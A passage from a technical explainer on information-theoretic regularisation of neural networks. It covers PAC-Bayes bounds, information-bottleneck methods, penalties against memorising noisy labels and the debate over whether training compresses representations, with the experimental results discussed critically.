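Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives the square root. If we instead keep $\lambda$ fixed and add training loss to both sides, we find that expected test loss is at most training loss plus $I(W;S)/\lambda$ plus a constant. This justifies an information penalty, because minimising training loss plus a penalty of weight $1/\lambda$ minimises an upper bound on test loss.

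The bound depends on how much information the network stores per training example. With a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most 0.06 for a network that stores 0.01 bits per example and at most 0.59 for one that stores 1 bit. If the stored information grows in proportion to the data, collecting more data does not lower the bound.

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a single training set instead of an average over many. It concerns a network with noisy weights, which draws them afresh from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction. Someone must fix a second distribution, the prior $P$, without using the data. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, give a simple version for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

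$$\text{test loss}(Q) \le \text{training loss}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{D(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound holds for every $Q$ at once, so it still holds for a $Q$ found by minimising the right-hand side. The right-hand side can therefore serve as the training objective, with the square root as its penalty and no penalty weight to tune.

### What replaces the mutual information

Nobody can compute $I(W;S)$ directly for a realistic network. It equals the average divergence $D(Q_S\,\|\,\bar{Q})$, where $Q_S$ is the distribution of weights after training on $S$, and $\bar{Q}$ is the average of $Q_S$ over all training sets the source could have produced. Finding $\bar{Q}$ would require many fresh datasets and a training run on each, but in practice only one dataset is available.

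Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, replace $\bar{Q}$ with a fixed prior $P$. This can only overstate the information, because

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[D(Q_S\,\|\,P)\right] = I(W;S) + D(\bar{Q}\,\|\,P).$$

The last term can be large. Suppose that training moves one weight from 0 to about 3 whatever the dataset, with noise of standard deviation 1. That weight holds no information about the dataset, but under a prior centred on 0 with the same standard deviation, its penalty is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. A penalty based on $P$ therefore also discourages changes that training would make on any dataset.

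The substitute is the same divergence that the bits-back argument gives as the description length of a noisy weight. Penalising it gives an objective close to Hinton and van Camp's, but now with a guarantee.

### Training on the bound itself

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, tried this on MNIST, reduced to telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They first trained networks normally on 55,000 images. Starting from those weights, they trained a mean and a noise level for each weight to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the network's random starting weights.

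The table gives error rates in per cent. The guarantee is an upper bound on the test error of the noisy network.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary: training | test | gap | Bound: training | test | gap | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 16.1 |
| Two of 1,200 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
| Three of 600 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 20.1 |
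| One of 600, random labels | 0.7 | 50.8 | 50.1 | 11.2 | 50.3 | 39.1 | vacuous |

The gap shrank because training error rose more than test error. In all six networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained on true labels, training error rose by 2.5 to 2.9 points and test error by 1.6 to 2.0 points, which roughly doubled test error. The experiment is therefore no evidence that the penalty improves predictions. This does not count against the paper, which aimed to give a meaningful guarantee for networks with far more weights than training examples. A guarantee of at most 16% error was remarkable for a network with 471,000 weights.

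The loss of accuracy probably has two causes. The guarantee covers only the noisy network, and the noise itself causes some errors. The bound also greatly overstates how far test error can exceed training error. For the network in the first row, it allows 13.3 points, but the actual difference was 0.6. An objective that overestimates the harm from information by a factor of about 20 will give up too much accuracy to remove that information.

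Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tightened the bound and reduced the amount of information it penalises. Let $K$ be the divergence plus the logarithmic term, divided by $n$. At zero training loss, the simple bound is $\sqrt{K/2}$ and their preferred one is $2K$, so a $K$ of 0.01 gives 0.07 and 0.02. They also tried priors trained in the ordinary way on part of the data. The bound remains valid if it is computed on the rest of the data, and the penalty then covers only what the network learns after the prior is trained.

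They report test errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparable to those of ordinary training, with much tighter guarantees than before. But the penalty probably isn't responsible for the accuracy. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, point out that on CIFAR-10 the final distribution barely differed from the trained prior and performed no better. The network had learned through ordinary training on one part of the data, and the other part served much like a test set.

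García-Pérez and colleagues therefore went back to priors centred on random weights. They trained networks with 600 units per hidden layer on all ten MNIST digits, using three objectives: the bound that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues preferred, a tighter formula that García-Pérez and colleagues devised, and the PAC-Bayes bound from which both formulas derive, whose gradient they worked out directly.

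| Objective | Training error | Test error | Guarantee | Divergence per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' bound | 30.1% | 29.2% | 42.5% | 0.033 nats |
| Tighter formula | 17.4% | 16.3% | 33.5% | 0.065 nats |
| Underlying bound | 20.7% | 19.7% | 35.6% | 0.052 nats |

The gap has closed and is slightly negative, probably because the training figures are cautious estimates. But test error is many times the 2% or less that ordinary networks reach on these digits. Some of this error comes from the noise in the weights, as fixing every weight at its mean cuts the test error in the middle row to 9.6%. The networks that kept more information also had lower test error and better guarantees, so the objectives penalised information too heavily even for certifying the error rate. When García-Pérez and colleagues tuned the penalty weight, all three objectives gave a guaranteed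 error rate of at most 31.5%, with a divergence of about 0.11 nats per example.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. Their best guarantee was a test error of at most 73.8%, compared with 90% for guessing, for a network with only about 10,000 weights. A network with about 316,000 weights came close, at 75.8%, but in still larger networks the divergence went to zero, meaning that the weights stayed at the prior and the network learned nothing. Hinton and van Camp's full penalty had likewise favoured a network whose output did not depend on its input. García-Pérez and colleagues blame the fact that the divergence adds up over all the weights, including the many directions in which a deep network's weights can move without much effect on its function. Methods that compress a network before computing its bound avoid much of this problem.

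### The PAC-Bayes information bottleneck

In *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave up the guarantee and looked for an estimate of the information that took less computation and would improve accuracy when used as a penalty. They minimised the training loss plus $\beta\, I(W;S)$, where $I(W;S)$ is the information that the weights $W$ hold about the training data $S$, and $\beta$ is tuned.

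1. They assume that the trained weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta_S$ for a given dataset, and that the average over datasets is a Gaussian with mean $\theta_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. If the two covariances are proportional, the only part of the divergence that varies is half of $(\theta_S-\theta_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta_S-\theta_0)$.
2. The covariance $\Sigma_0$ describes how much the trained weights would vary from one dataset to another. One could estimate it by resampling the training set many times and retraining on each sample, but this is too expensive.
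3. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, approximate how the weights would shift if one example counted for more or less. Using them in place of retraining gives $\Sigma_0 \approx F^{-1}/n$. Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which Wang and colleagues estimate by multiplying each loss gradient by its own transpose and averaging.
4. Substituting this into the expression from step 1, and dropping the constant factor, gives

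$$\tilde{I} = n\,(\theta_S-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta_S-\theta_0) = \frac{n}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[(\theta_S-\theta_0)^\top g_t\right]^2,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the $t$-th batch of examples. The second form needs no large matrix, only the product of two long vectors for each batch.

The resulting penalty is a squared distance from $\theta_0$ that counts a direction more heavily when the loss is more sensitive to it. If $F$ were the identity matrix, it would be an L2 penalty on the distance from $\theta_0$, and if $\theta_0$ were also zero, it would be weight decay. Using the Fisher matrix prevents the penalty from depending on the units of the weights, as an L2 penalty does. If we express a weight in units ten times smaller, its value grows tenfold and its gradient shrinks tenfold. These changes cancel in the Fisher penalty, while an L2 penalty on that weight would grow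 a hundredfold.

In other respects the estimate is closer to a norm than to a count of bits. Step 1 treats the terms that depend on the noise level as constants, although in the code for noisy weights these terms offered the larger reduction in length. The estimate also depends on $\theta_0$, which Wang and colleagues take from a preliminary run of ordinary training. If that run uses the same examples, the penalty does not count anything the network learned from them in that run.

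They tested the method on a VGG network with two blocks removed to save memory. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval in brackets. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, STL10 is another set of object photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Plain training | L2 penalty | Dropout | Information penalty |
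|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.03 (0.57) | 77.13 (0.53) | 78.95 (0.60) | 80.19 (0.42) |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.07 (0.44) | 50.84 (0.71) | 52.34 (0.66) | 56.47 (0.62) |
| STL10 | 54.31 (0.65) | 55.30 (0.68) | 56.35 (0.78) | 58.83 (0.75) |
| SVHN | 93.57 (0.67) | 93.60 (0.68) | 93.61 (0.76) | 93.88 (0.88) |

The information penalty gives the highest accuracy on all four datasets. On SVHN the difference is well within the error bars, but on CIFAR-100 its accuracy is more than 4 points higher than that of every alternative. Training with this penalty, unlike training on a PAC-Bayes bound, was associated with better predictions on new examples.

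The baselines are modest, though. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an Inception network without explicit regularisation reached 85.7% on CIFAR-10, above the best score in this table. Wang and colleagues fixed the dropout rate at 0.1 but tuned the penalty weight and noise scale of their own method. Oddly, L2 scored 1.2 points below plain training on CIFAR-100, even though the penalty weights they tried included one in a million, which should have almost no effect. This suggests that some differences of about a point come from tuning or chance that the confidence intervals leave out.

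The method also adds random noise to every training step, which none of the baselines do. Wang and colleagues add it to sample from the distribution over weights that minimises the penalised objective. They prove that this distribution gives each setting $w$ a probability proportional to $p(w)\,e^{-\text{training loss}(w)/\beta}$, where $p(w)$ is the prior. Gradient descent with added noise, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, draws samples from approximately this distribution. But noise can improve generalisation by itself, and the table includes no run with the noise and without the penalty, so the two effects cannot be separated.

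Wang and colleagues report that the penalised VGG network had the lowest estimated information during training, and they attribute its accuracy to forgetting the training set. But the table has no training accuracies, so it is also unclear how the gap changed. The gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed by about 3 points if every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, and by more if the penalty also lowered training accuracy.

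### Why wrong labels are the best case for the penalty

An information penalty should help most when some training labels are wrong. Achille and Soatto split the expected training loss into parts that show why. For a fixed source of data, and with cross-entropy summed over the training examples, the split reduces to

$$\text{training loss} = H(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) - I(W;\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) + \text{mismatch}.$$

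The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the labels $\mathbf{y}$ given the inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and the source. The second is the information about those labels that the weights have memorised. The mismatch is the divergence of the network's output probabilities from the best ones possible given its weights. Because the second term has a minus sign, training rewards memorisation. Adding $I(W;\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})$ back as a penalty removes this reward. The network can then lower its objective only by bringing its outputs closer to the true label probabilities, which also helps on new examples.

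The memorised information cannot exceed $H(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})$. When labels are clean and the input determines the label, this is close to zero, so the penalty has almost nothing to remove. If 80% of MNIST labels are replaced with a random wrong digit, the uncertainty rises to 3.26 bits per label, and a network can memorise up to that much for every example. Achille and Soatto add that the useful information, about the source of the data, stays below a fixed limit as the dataset grows, while the information needed to memorise wrong labels grows in proportion to the dataset. With enough data, a penalty can therefore outweigh the benefit of memorising wrong labels and still let the network learn the pattern.

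Wrong labels also change what counts as a good training error. A network that always predicts the true digit has an 80% error rate on the corrupted training labels, so the rise in training error that made Dziugaite and Roy's result unimpressive is desirable here. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that any network with no memorised label information must have an average error rate of at least 80% on this training set, and that memorising one bit per example lowers this minimum to 40.5%.

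### Random labels and the critical penalty weight

Achille and Soatto used completely random labels to predict how large the penalty must be to stop memorisation. Their objective is the summed training loss plus $\beta$ times the information the weights hold about the training data, so $\beta = 1$ corresponds to the full MDL penalty, at which memorising random labels no longer lowers the objective. A network that stores labels with perfect efficiency should therefore memorise all of them when $\beta$ is below 1 and none when it is above 1.

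They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The computable penalty was again a divergence from a prior, and each weight had multiplicative noise whose level was adjusted during training. As $\beta$ increased, a small version of AlexNet switched sharply from fitting the labels to not fitting them near $\beta = 1$, for training sets of various sizes. Two other designs switched at similar values on 10,000 examples. All three switched somewhat below 1, as expected if the networks store labels less efficiently than the ideal. With a light penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, fitting random labels took about 3 nats per example, compared with a minimum of 2.30 for ten classes.

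With real labels, the network could still fit the data without much overfitting over a wide range of $\beta$ above 1, and test accuracy was highest near $\beta = 1$. On a larger convolutional network, test error was high at both extremes of $\beta$ and lower in between, whereas adding more weights only made test error level off. These results are direct evidence that a moderate information penalty can lower test error on real images. However, they compare the same noisy method at different values of $\beta$, so they do not show that it works better than well-tuned ordinary safeguards against overfitting.

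The critical value also helps explain the last row of Dziugaite and Roy's table. Their network still fitted 89% of the random labels, although a network that learned nothing would have had a far better bound. Their penalty grows with the square root of the divergence, so each extra nat adds less to the penalty as the total rises. At the 201,131 nats reported for this network, the slope of the square root is equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.13. Training began from weights that had already memorised the labels, and a penalty this weak did little to remove that information.

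### Limiting what the weights learn about wrong labels

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed a penalty that applies only to the information weights hold about the labels. They argue that limiting this should take priority over limiting information about the inputs, because fitting label noise stops Xu and Raginsky's bound from improving with more data. Labels affect the weights only through the gradients during training, so the weights can't hold more label information than the gradients do. To estimate the label information in the gradients, they trained a second network to predict the classifier's gradients from the images without seeing the labels. Gradients that are harder to predict may carry more label information.

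Adding this quantity to the loss penalised it directly but weakly. In the practical version, the classifier could reduce the penalty only by shrinking the inputs to its last layer, so the penalty again became a kind of norm penalty, this time on activations.

Harutyunyan and colleagues' main method, LIMIT, replaces the classifier's gradients with ones predicted by a second network. Only the second network learns from the labels. Since it could memorise them and pass them on to the classifier, LIMIT also penalises the size of the predicted gradients. The researchers found this penalty essential.

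The table gives percentage test accuracy on MNIST after training on 48,000 images with different shares of wrong labels. The test labels are all correct, so the difference between training and test scores is not strictly the generalisation gap. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose every model by its accuracy on held-out noisy labels, so ordinary training also benefited from stopping before the network memorised too much.

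| Method | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 99.2 | 97.2 | 87.2 |
| Gaussian noise added to gradients | 97.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
| Absolute-error loss | 99.1 | 98.1 | 93.2 |
| Direct information penalty | 99.2 | 98.2 | 89.3 |
| LIMIT, squared error | 99.3 | 98.6 | 94.7 |
| LIMIT, absolute error | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.7 |

As the theory predicts, methods that limit information make almost no difference with clean labels but help when many labels are wrong. With 80% wrong labels, the best version of LIMIT raises accuracy by 10.5 points. Unlike Wang and colleagues' experiment, this one tests adding noise alone as a control, which did not help at 80%. Limiting information does not explain the whole gain, because absolute error is known to resist wrong labels and gains 6 points by itself. The squared-error version of LIMIT does not have that advantage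 and still gains 7.5 points.

In a similar experiment with 80% wrong labels, the classifier's training accuracy under LIMIT stayed near the ideal 20%, while networks with dropout or weight decay soon exceeded it by memorising. The second network also tended to predict the gradient that the correct label would have given. A large distance between the predicted and actual gradients was therefore a good sign of a wrong label, even in the hardest case that Harutyunyan and colleagues tested.

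These results are much better evidence for limiting label information than for using a penalty term to limit it. The direct penalty gained only 2.1 points when 80% of the labels were wrong, and Harutyunyan and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary training with the squared-error version of LIMIT, using a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier.

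| Share of wrong labels | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 92.7 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 38.8 |
| LIMIT | 93.5 | 90.7 | 86.6 | 73.7 | 38.7 |
| LIMIT, second network pretrained | 93.3 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 44.1 |

The pretrained second network began as the best ordinary classifier. Its advantage over ordinary training grows from 0.6 points with clean labels to 12.9 points with 60% wrong labels, then falls to 5.3 points at 80%, where few correct labels remain to learn from. Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single run, but most of the differences are too large for that to matter much.

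Networks can resist random labelling mistakes more easily than human ones, which often depend on the image. Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with about 40% wrong labels, contains mistakes of the human kind. On this dataset, the pretrained version of LIMIT reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training and 71.2% for DMI, a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels.

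## Penalising what internal representations retain, and the entropy of outputs

A complexity penalty can also act on what a network computes from each input, instead of on its weights. A deep network processes an input in layers, and the numbers a middle layer produces are the network's internal representation of that input. An image of a handwritten digit shows which digit it is and also the slant of the writing and the thickness of the pen. The slant and thickness don't help to classify the digit, and dropping them leaves the later layers fewer accidental details to fit.

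Tishby and colleagues turned this idea into an objective in 1999 and called it the information bottleneck. It rewards a representation $Z$ for its information about the label $Y$ and penalises its information about the input $X$, so training maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X).$$

Zaidi and colleagues call the first term relevance and the second complexity. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss and the input is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. A representation that repeats the input exactly has a complexity of 1 bit and a relevance of 0.53 bits. If the representation instead flips the input one time in ten, complexity falls to 0.53 bits and relevance to 0.32. The flips reduce relevance by 0.21 bits and complexity by 0.47 bits, so the noisier representation scores higher when $\beta$ is above about 0.45.

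### A bottleneck that gradient descent can train

Neither mutual information is practical to compute for images and deep networks. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both with bounds that a network can be trained to optimise, a method known as VIB.

1. An encoder network converts each input into a mean and a noise level for each of $K$ numbers, then draws the representation $z$ from that Gaussian distribution.
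2. A decoder network predicts the label from $z$. A low cross-entropy guarantees that $z$ holds a lot of information about the label, so cross-entropy can stand in for the first term.
3. A fixed Gaussian $r$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, stands in for the average distribution of $z$ over all inputs. The KL divergence from $r$ can only overstate the information about the input.

Training then minimises, averaged over the training examples,

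$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y\mid z)\right] + \beta\, D\left(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\right),$$

where $p(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution and $q(y\mid z)$ is the decoder's prediction.

The penalty in bits follows the same formula as for noisy weights, but it now applies to each input's representation, regardless of how many weights the encoder has. Raising $\beta$ pushes the encoder to add noise or to move its means towards zero, until different inputs become hard to tell apart.

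Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with $K = 256$, using a small network without convolutions. The table gives the test errors they measured and, where available, those Pereyra and colleagues had reported for the same design. Label smoothing trains the network on slightly uncertain labels, and the confidence penalty rewards uncertain outputs.

| Method | Alemi and colleagues' runs | Pereyra and colleagues' runs |
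|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.38% | |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| VIB, $\beta = 0.001$ | 1.13% | |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so VIB made 25 fewer mistakes than the unpenalised network but only 4 fewer than Pereyra and colleagues' best result. Alemi and colleagues do not claim that VIB is the best safeguard against overfitting.

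They plot the gap between training and test error but give no figures for it. When $\beta$ was very small, the encoder reduced its noise almost to zero and test error was above training error. If the unpenalised network fitted its training data perfectly, its gap was 1.38 percentage points. The gap with VIB cannot have been more than 1.13 points, so on that assumption VIB narrowed it by at least 0.25 points. Above a $\beta$ of about 0.01, the error rate rose steeply, because the representation held less than the 3.32 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The best results came when the representation held between 10 and 100 bits per image.

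On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained small networks on features from an existing classifier. With $\beta = 0.01$, accuracy was 80.12% and the representation held about 45 bits per image. With $\beta = 0$, accuracy was 78.87% and the representation held over 10,000 bits. The penalty improved accuracy by 1.25 points, although the original classifier was slightly better, at 80.4%.

*Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader test, in which one convolutional design was trained on three datasets, each at three sizes, with results averaged over 25 runs for each combination. The table gives test error in per cent for the smallest and largest training sets. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing. The last row shows results for Wang and colleagues' penalty on the information in the weights.

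| Method | Fashion-MNIST, 1,250 | 20,000 | SVHN, 1,250 | 20,000 | CIFAR-10, 1,250 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.6 | 10.2 | 30.0 | 11.8 | 61.5 | 32.8 |
| L2 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 29.6 | 11.2 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| Dropout | 18.6 | 10.2 | 29.7 | 11.8 | 61.5 | 32.7 |
| VIB | 17.6 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 11.3 | 59.8 | 31.8 |
| Weight information | 18.4 | 10.0 | 29.4 | 11.6 | 61.2 | 32.5 |

VIB beat the unpenalised network in eight of the nine combinations, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. In the ninth, SVHN with 1,250 examples, VIB raised the error by more than 10 points, and results varied widely between runs. The comparison favours VIB somewhat, because Lyu and colleagues chose its penalty weight from seven values but fixed the strength of L2 and dropout.

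Wang and colleagues' penalty lowered error by 0.1 to 0.6 points here, much less than in their own experiments. Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because the method saves computation by updating the penalty's gradient only once per pass through the data.

### Does ordinary training compress representations?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that ordinary training compresses representations even without a bottleneck term, and that this compression largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting. If so, an explicit penalty would strengthen an effect that already makes networks generalise.

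They studied a small two-class problem with 12 binary inputs, which give 4,096 possible patterns. Their network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins, assigned each neuron's output to its bin, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred across the 4,096 patterns.

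Training had two phases. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the remaining thousands, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Once the training error is small, the steps are mostly noise and the weights drift at random.

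Compression did not always help, even in these experiments. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of their information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this overfitting and attributed it largely to compression.

The measurement had a more basic problem. In a deterministic network, the same input always produces the same representation. The tanh function never maps two different numbers to the same output, so for almost any setting of the weights, all 4,096 patterns have different representations, and each exact representation identifies the pattern that produced it. Every layer, even one with three neurons, therefore holds $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits about the input throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, the information is infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits.

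In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues concluded that the reported changes must come from the rounding. With finer bins, the measured information approached 12 bits and stopped changing.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explained the apparent compression with a single tanh neuron. As its weight grows from a small value, the outputs spread over more bins, and the measured information rises towards a maximum of $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. When the weight is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are in use and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information in a tanh network rises and then falls.

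Most modern networks instead use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its outputs have no upper limit to cluster near. When Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, the information about the input rose throughout training, and the network still generalised well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks on MNIST, using a different estimator. They also trained tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, and saw just as much compression.

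Their experiments include every combination of compression and generalisation:

| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | tanh network, original set-up | tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Does not compress | ReLU network | linear network with as many examples as inputs |

*Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a response to Saxe and colleagues that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell gave this objection some support in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Using bins that adapted to each network's outputs, they found compression without saturating functions such as tanh, though the amount varied greatly with the starting weights. But better estimation cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Saxe and colleagues also calculated the information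 exactly for linear networks, under an assumed level of noise, and found no compression.

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a little noise to every hidden neuron during training and use, which makes the information finite and lets it change with the weights. On MNIST, small amounts of noise left the number of errors at about 50, so these networks behave much like ordinary ones. In the original 12-input problem, the noisy tanh network did compress, because inputs of the same class formed tight clusters that the noise blurred together. Its test loss began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two of its layers were still compressing. When a constraint on the weight matrices kept neurons from saturating, the network showed almost no compression. Its test loss did not rise, and its accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

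Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. The networks were small, but one clear counterexample refutes a general rule. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) also attributes the compression in tanh networks to injected randomness.

Compression may still have a weaker connection to generalisation. Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression in the last layer was correlated with generalisation, and that an L2 penalty increased compression and prevented overfitting, so smaller weights could explain both the compression and the generalisation. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Its information about the irrelevant inputs fell after an early rise, even though its total information about the input grew. This fits the original intuition about slant and pen thickness, but a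 penalty on $I(Z;X)$ applies to useful and irrelevant information alike.

An explicit penalty could still help. The VIB results suggest that a network can benefit from being made to compress its representations, even if it can generalise without compressing them. But the compression phase doesn't explain those results.

### An encoder that memorises and looks compressed

The theory behind the bottleneck has a gap of its own. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, asked whether a representation with low entropy guarantees a small difference between training and test error. For two classes, they proved that it does if the encoder was fixed without using the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is below $\varepsilon$ if the number of examples is at least

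$$\frac{2^{6H/\varepsilon} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the representation in bits.

Each bit removed cuts this number enormously, but it can still be impractically large. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that, for a representation of only 2 bits and an error of 1%, some problems need as many as $2^{100}$ examples. This is possible because a representation with low entropy can still take a vast number of rare values. If 1% of inputs are spread evenly over $2^{100}$ values, they add only about 1 bit to the entropy, yet a learner will almost never see the same one of these values twice.

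Even this guarantee no longer holds when the encoder is learned from the training data, as it is in every deep network. Yang and colleagues describe a counterexample from the same researchers, in which the encoder memorises the training labels and still looks compressed. In a simple version, there are two equally common classes, labelled 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs the memorised label for any training input and 0 for any other input. The representation never holds more than one bit, which is no more than a perfect classifier would need, but training error is zero and test error is one half.

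The bottleneck penalty does not capture the memorisation because the encoder's weights store all the memorised labels, while each input's representation contains only one. The same applies to VIB on MNIST, where a 10-bit representation can easily hold a memorised label of 3.32 bits. A penalty on the information in the weights would count all the memorised labels.

Yang and colleagues show what is missing by splitting the information that the training representations $Z^m$ hold about the $m$ training inputs $X^m$:

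$$I(X^m;Z^m) \le I(X^m;Z^m\mid\phi) + I(X^m;\phi).$$

Here $\phi$ is the learned encoder. The first term on the right assumes, as the classical theory does, that the encoder was fixed in advance. The second measures how much the encoder depends on the training inputs, and it is zero if training always produces the same encoder. Kawaguchi and colleagues had added a similar term to obtain a valid bound on the gap. Yang and colleagues prove that the second term is at most the expected description length of the encoder's weights. A sound theory of compressed representations therefore also has to limit the complexity of the weights, directly or indirectly.

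### Comparing training examples with unseen ones

It is possible to detect the encoder's dependence on the data without examining its weights. Take $n$ pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. If the representations reveal how the coins landed, the encoder treats training examples differently from others. Lyu and colleagues build on a bound of this kind for losses between 0 and 1:

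$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\, I(\text{representations};\,\text{coin tosses}\mid\text{pairs})},$$

with the information in nats.

This quantity detects the memorising encoder. If both labels in a pair are 0, both representations are 0 and reveal nothing about the toss. In the other three cases, anyone who knows the labels can tell from the representations which example was in the training set. The representations therefore reveal 0.75 bits per pair on average, and the ceiling on the gap is 1.02, well above the true gap of 0.5. A perfect classifier outputs the correct label for both examples, so its outputs reveal nothing about the toss and the ceiling is zero.

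Lyu and colleagues turned this into a penalty. During training, a second network learns to distinguish representations of training examples from those of unlabelled held-out ones, and the penalty trains the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. This method had the lowest test error in all nine combinations of dataset and training-set size. With 20,000 CIFAR-10 examples, its error was 31.1%, compared with 31.8% for VIB and 32.8% without a penalty. On SVHN with 1,250 examples, where VIB did badly, it reduced the error from 30.0% to 27.7%.

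The method has an advantage over the others in using additional images, but these must come from a suitable source. When Lyu and colleagues trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images but took the held-out images from SVHN, the error rose to 37.1%, worse than with no penalty. House numbers are probably too easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles for the comparison to reveal memorisation. The penalty is also closer to a direct measure of overfitting than to a measure of complexity, because even a very complicated encoder incurs no penalty if it treats training and unseen examples alike.

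Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski developed a related approach in *Minimum description length and generalization guarantees for representation learning* (2023) and a 2025 paper on Gaussian-mixture priors. Yang and colleagues explain that its "description length" is the expected KL divergence of the representations' distribution from a symmetric prior, not a direct measure of the model's description length. A symmetric prior must treat training and unseen examples alike, so it cannot predict the outputs of an encoder that memorises, and those outputs take extra bits to encode. A mixture prior has several peaks where VIB's has one, so it can give each class its own cluster, whereas VIB penalises a representation for being far from zero even if the distance only identifies the class.

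### Rewarding uncertain outputs

Entropy also appears in a widely used method that has a different purpose. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), Pereyra and colleagues minimised

$$\text{training loss} - \beta\, H\left(p(y\mid x)\right),$$

where $H(p(y\mid x))$ is the entropy of the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels, averaged over the training inputs. The minus sign means that training rewards higher entropy, whereas a penalty on the entropy of rounded weights rewards lower entropy.

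The signs differ because output entropy measures how unsure the network is about a given input, not how many bits it takes to describe the network. A network that ignores its input and gives every label the same probability is very simple but has the highest possible output entropy. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can also have high output entropy if it gives each memorised label only 60% probability.

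Changing only a network's confidence can narrow the gap between its training and test cross-entropy. Suppose a two-class classifier gets every training example right and 5% of test examples wrong, and always gives its chosen class the same probability.

| Probability of the chosen class | Training loss | Test loss | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 5 points |
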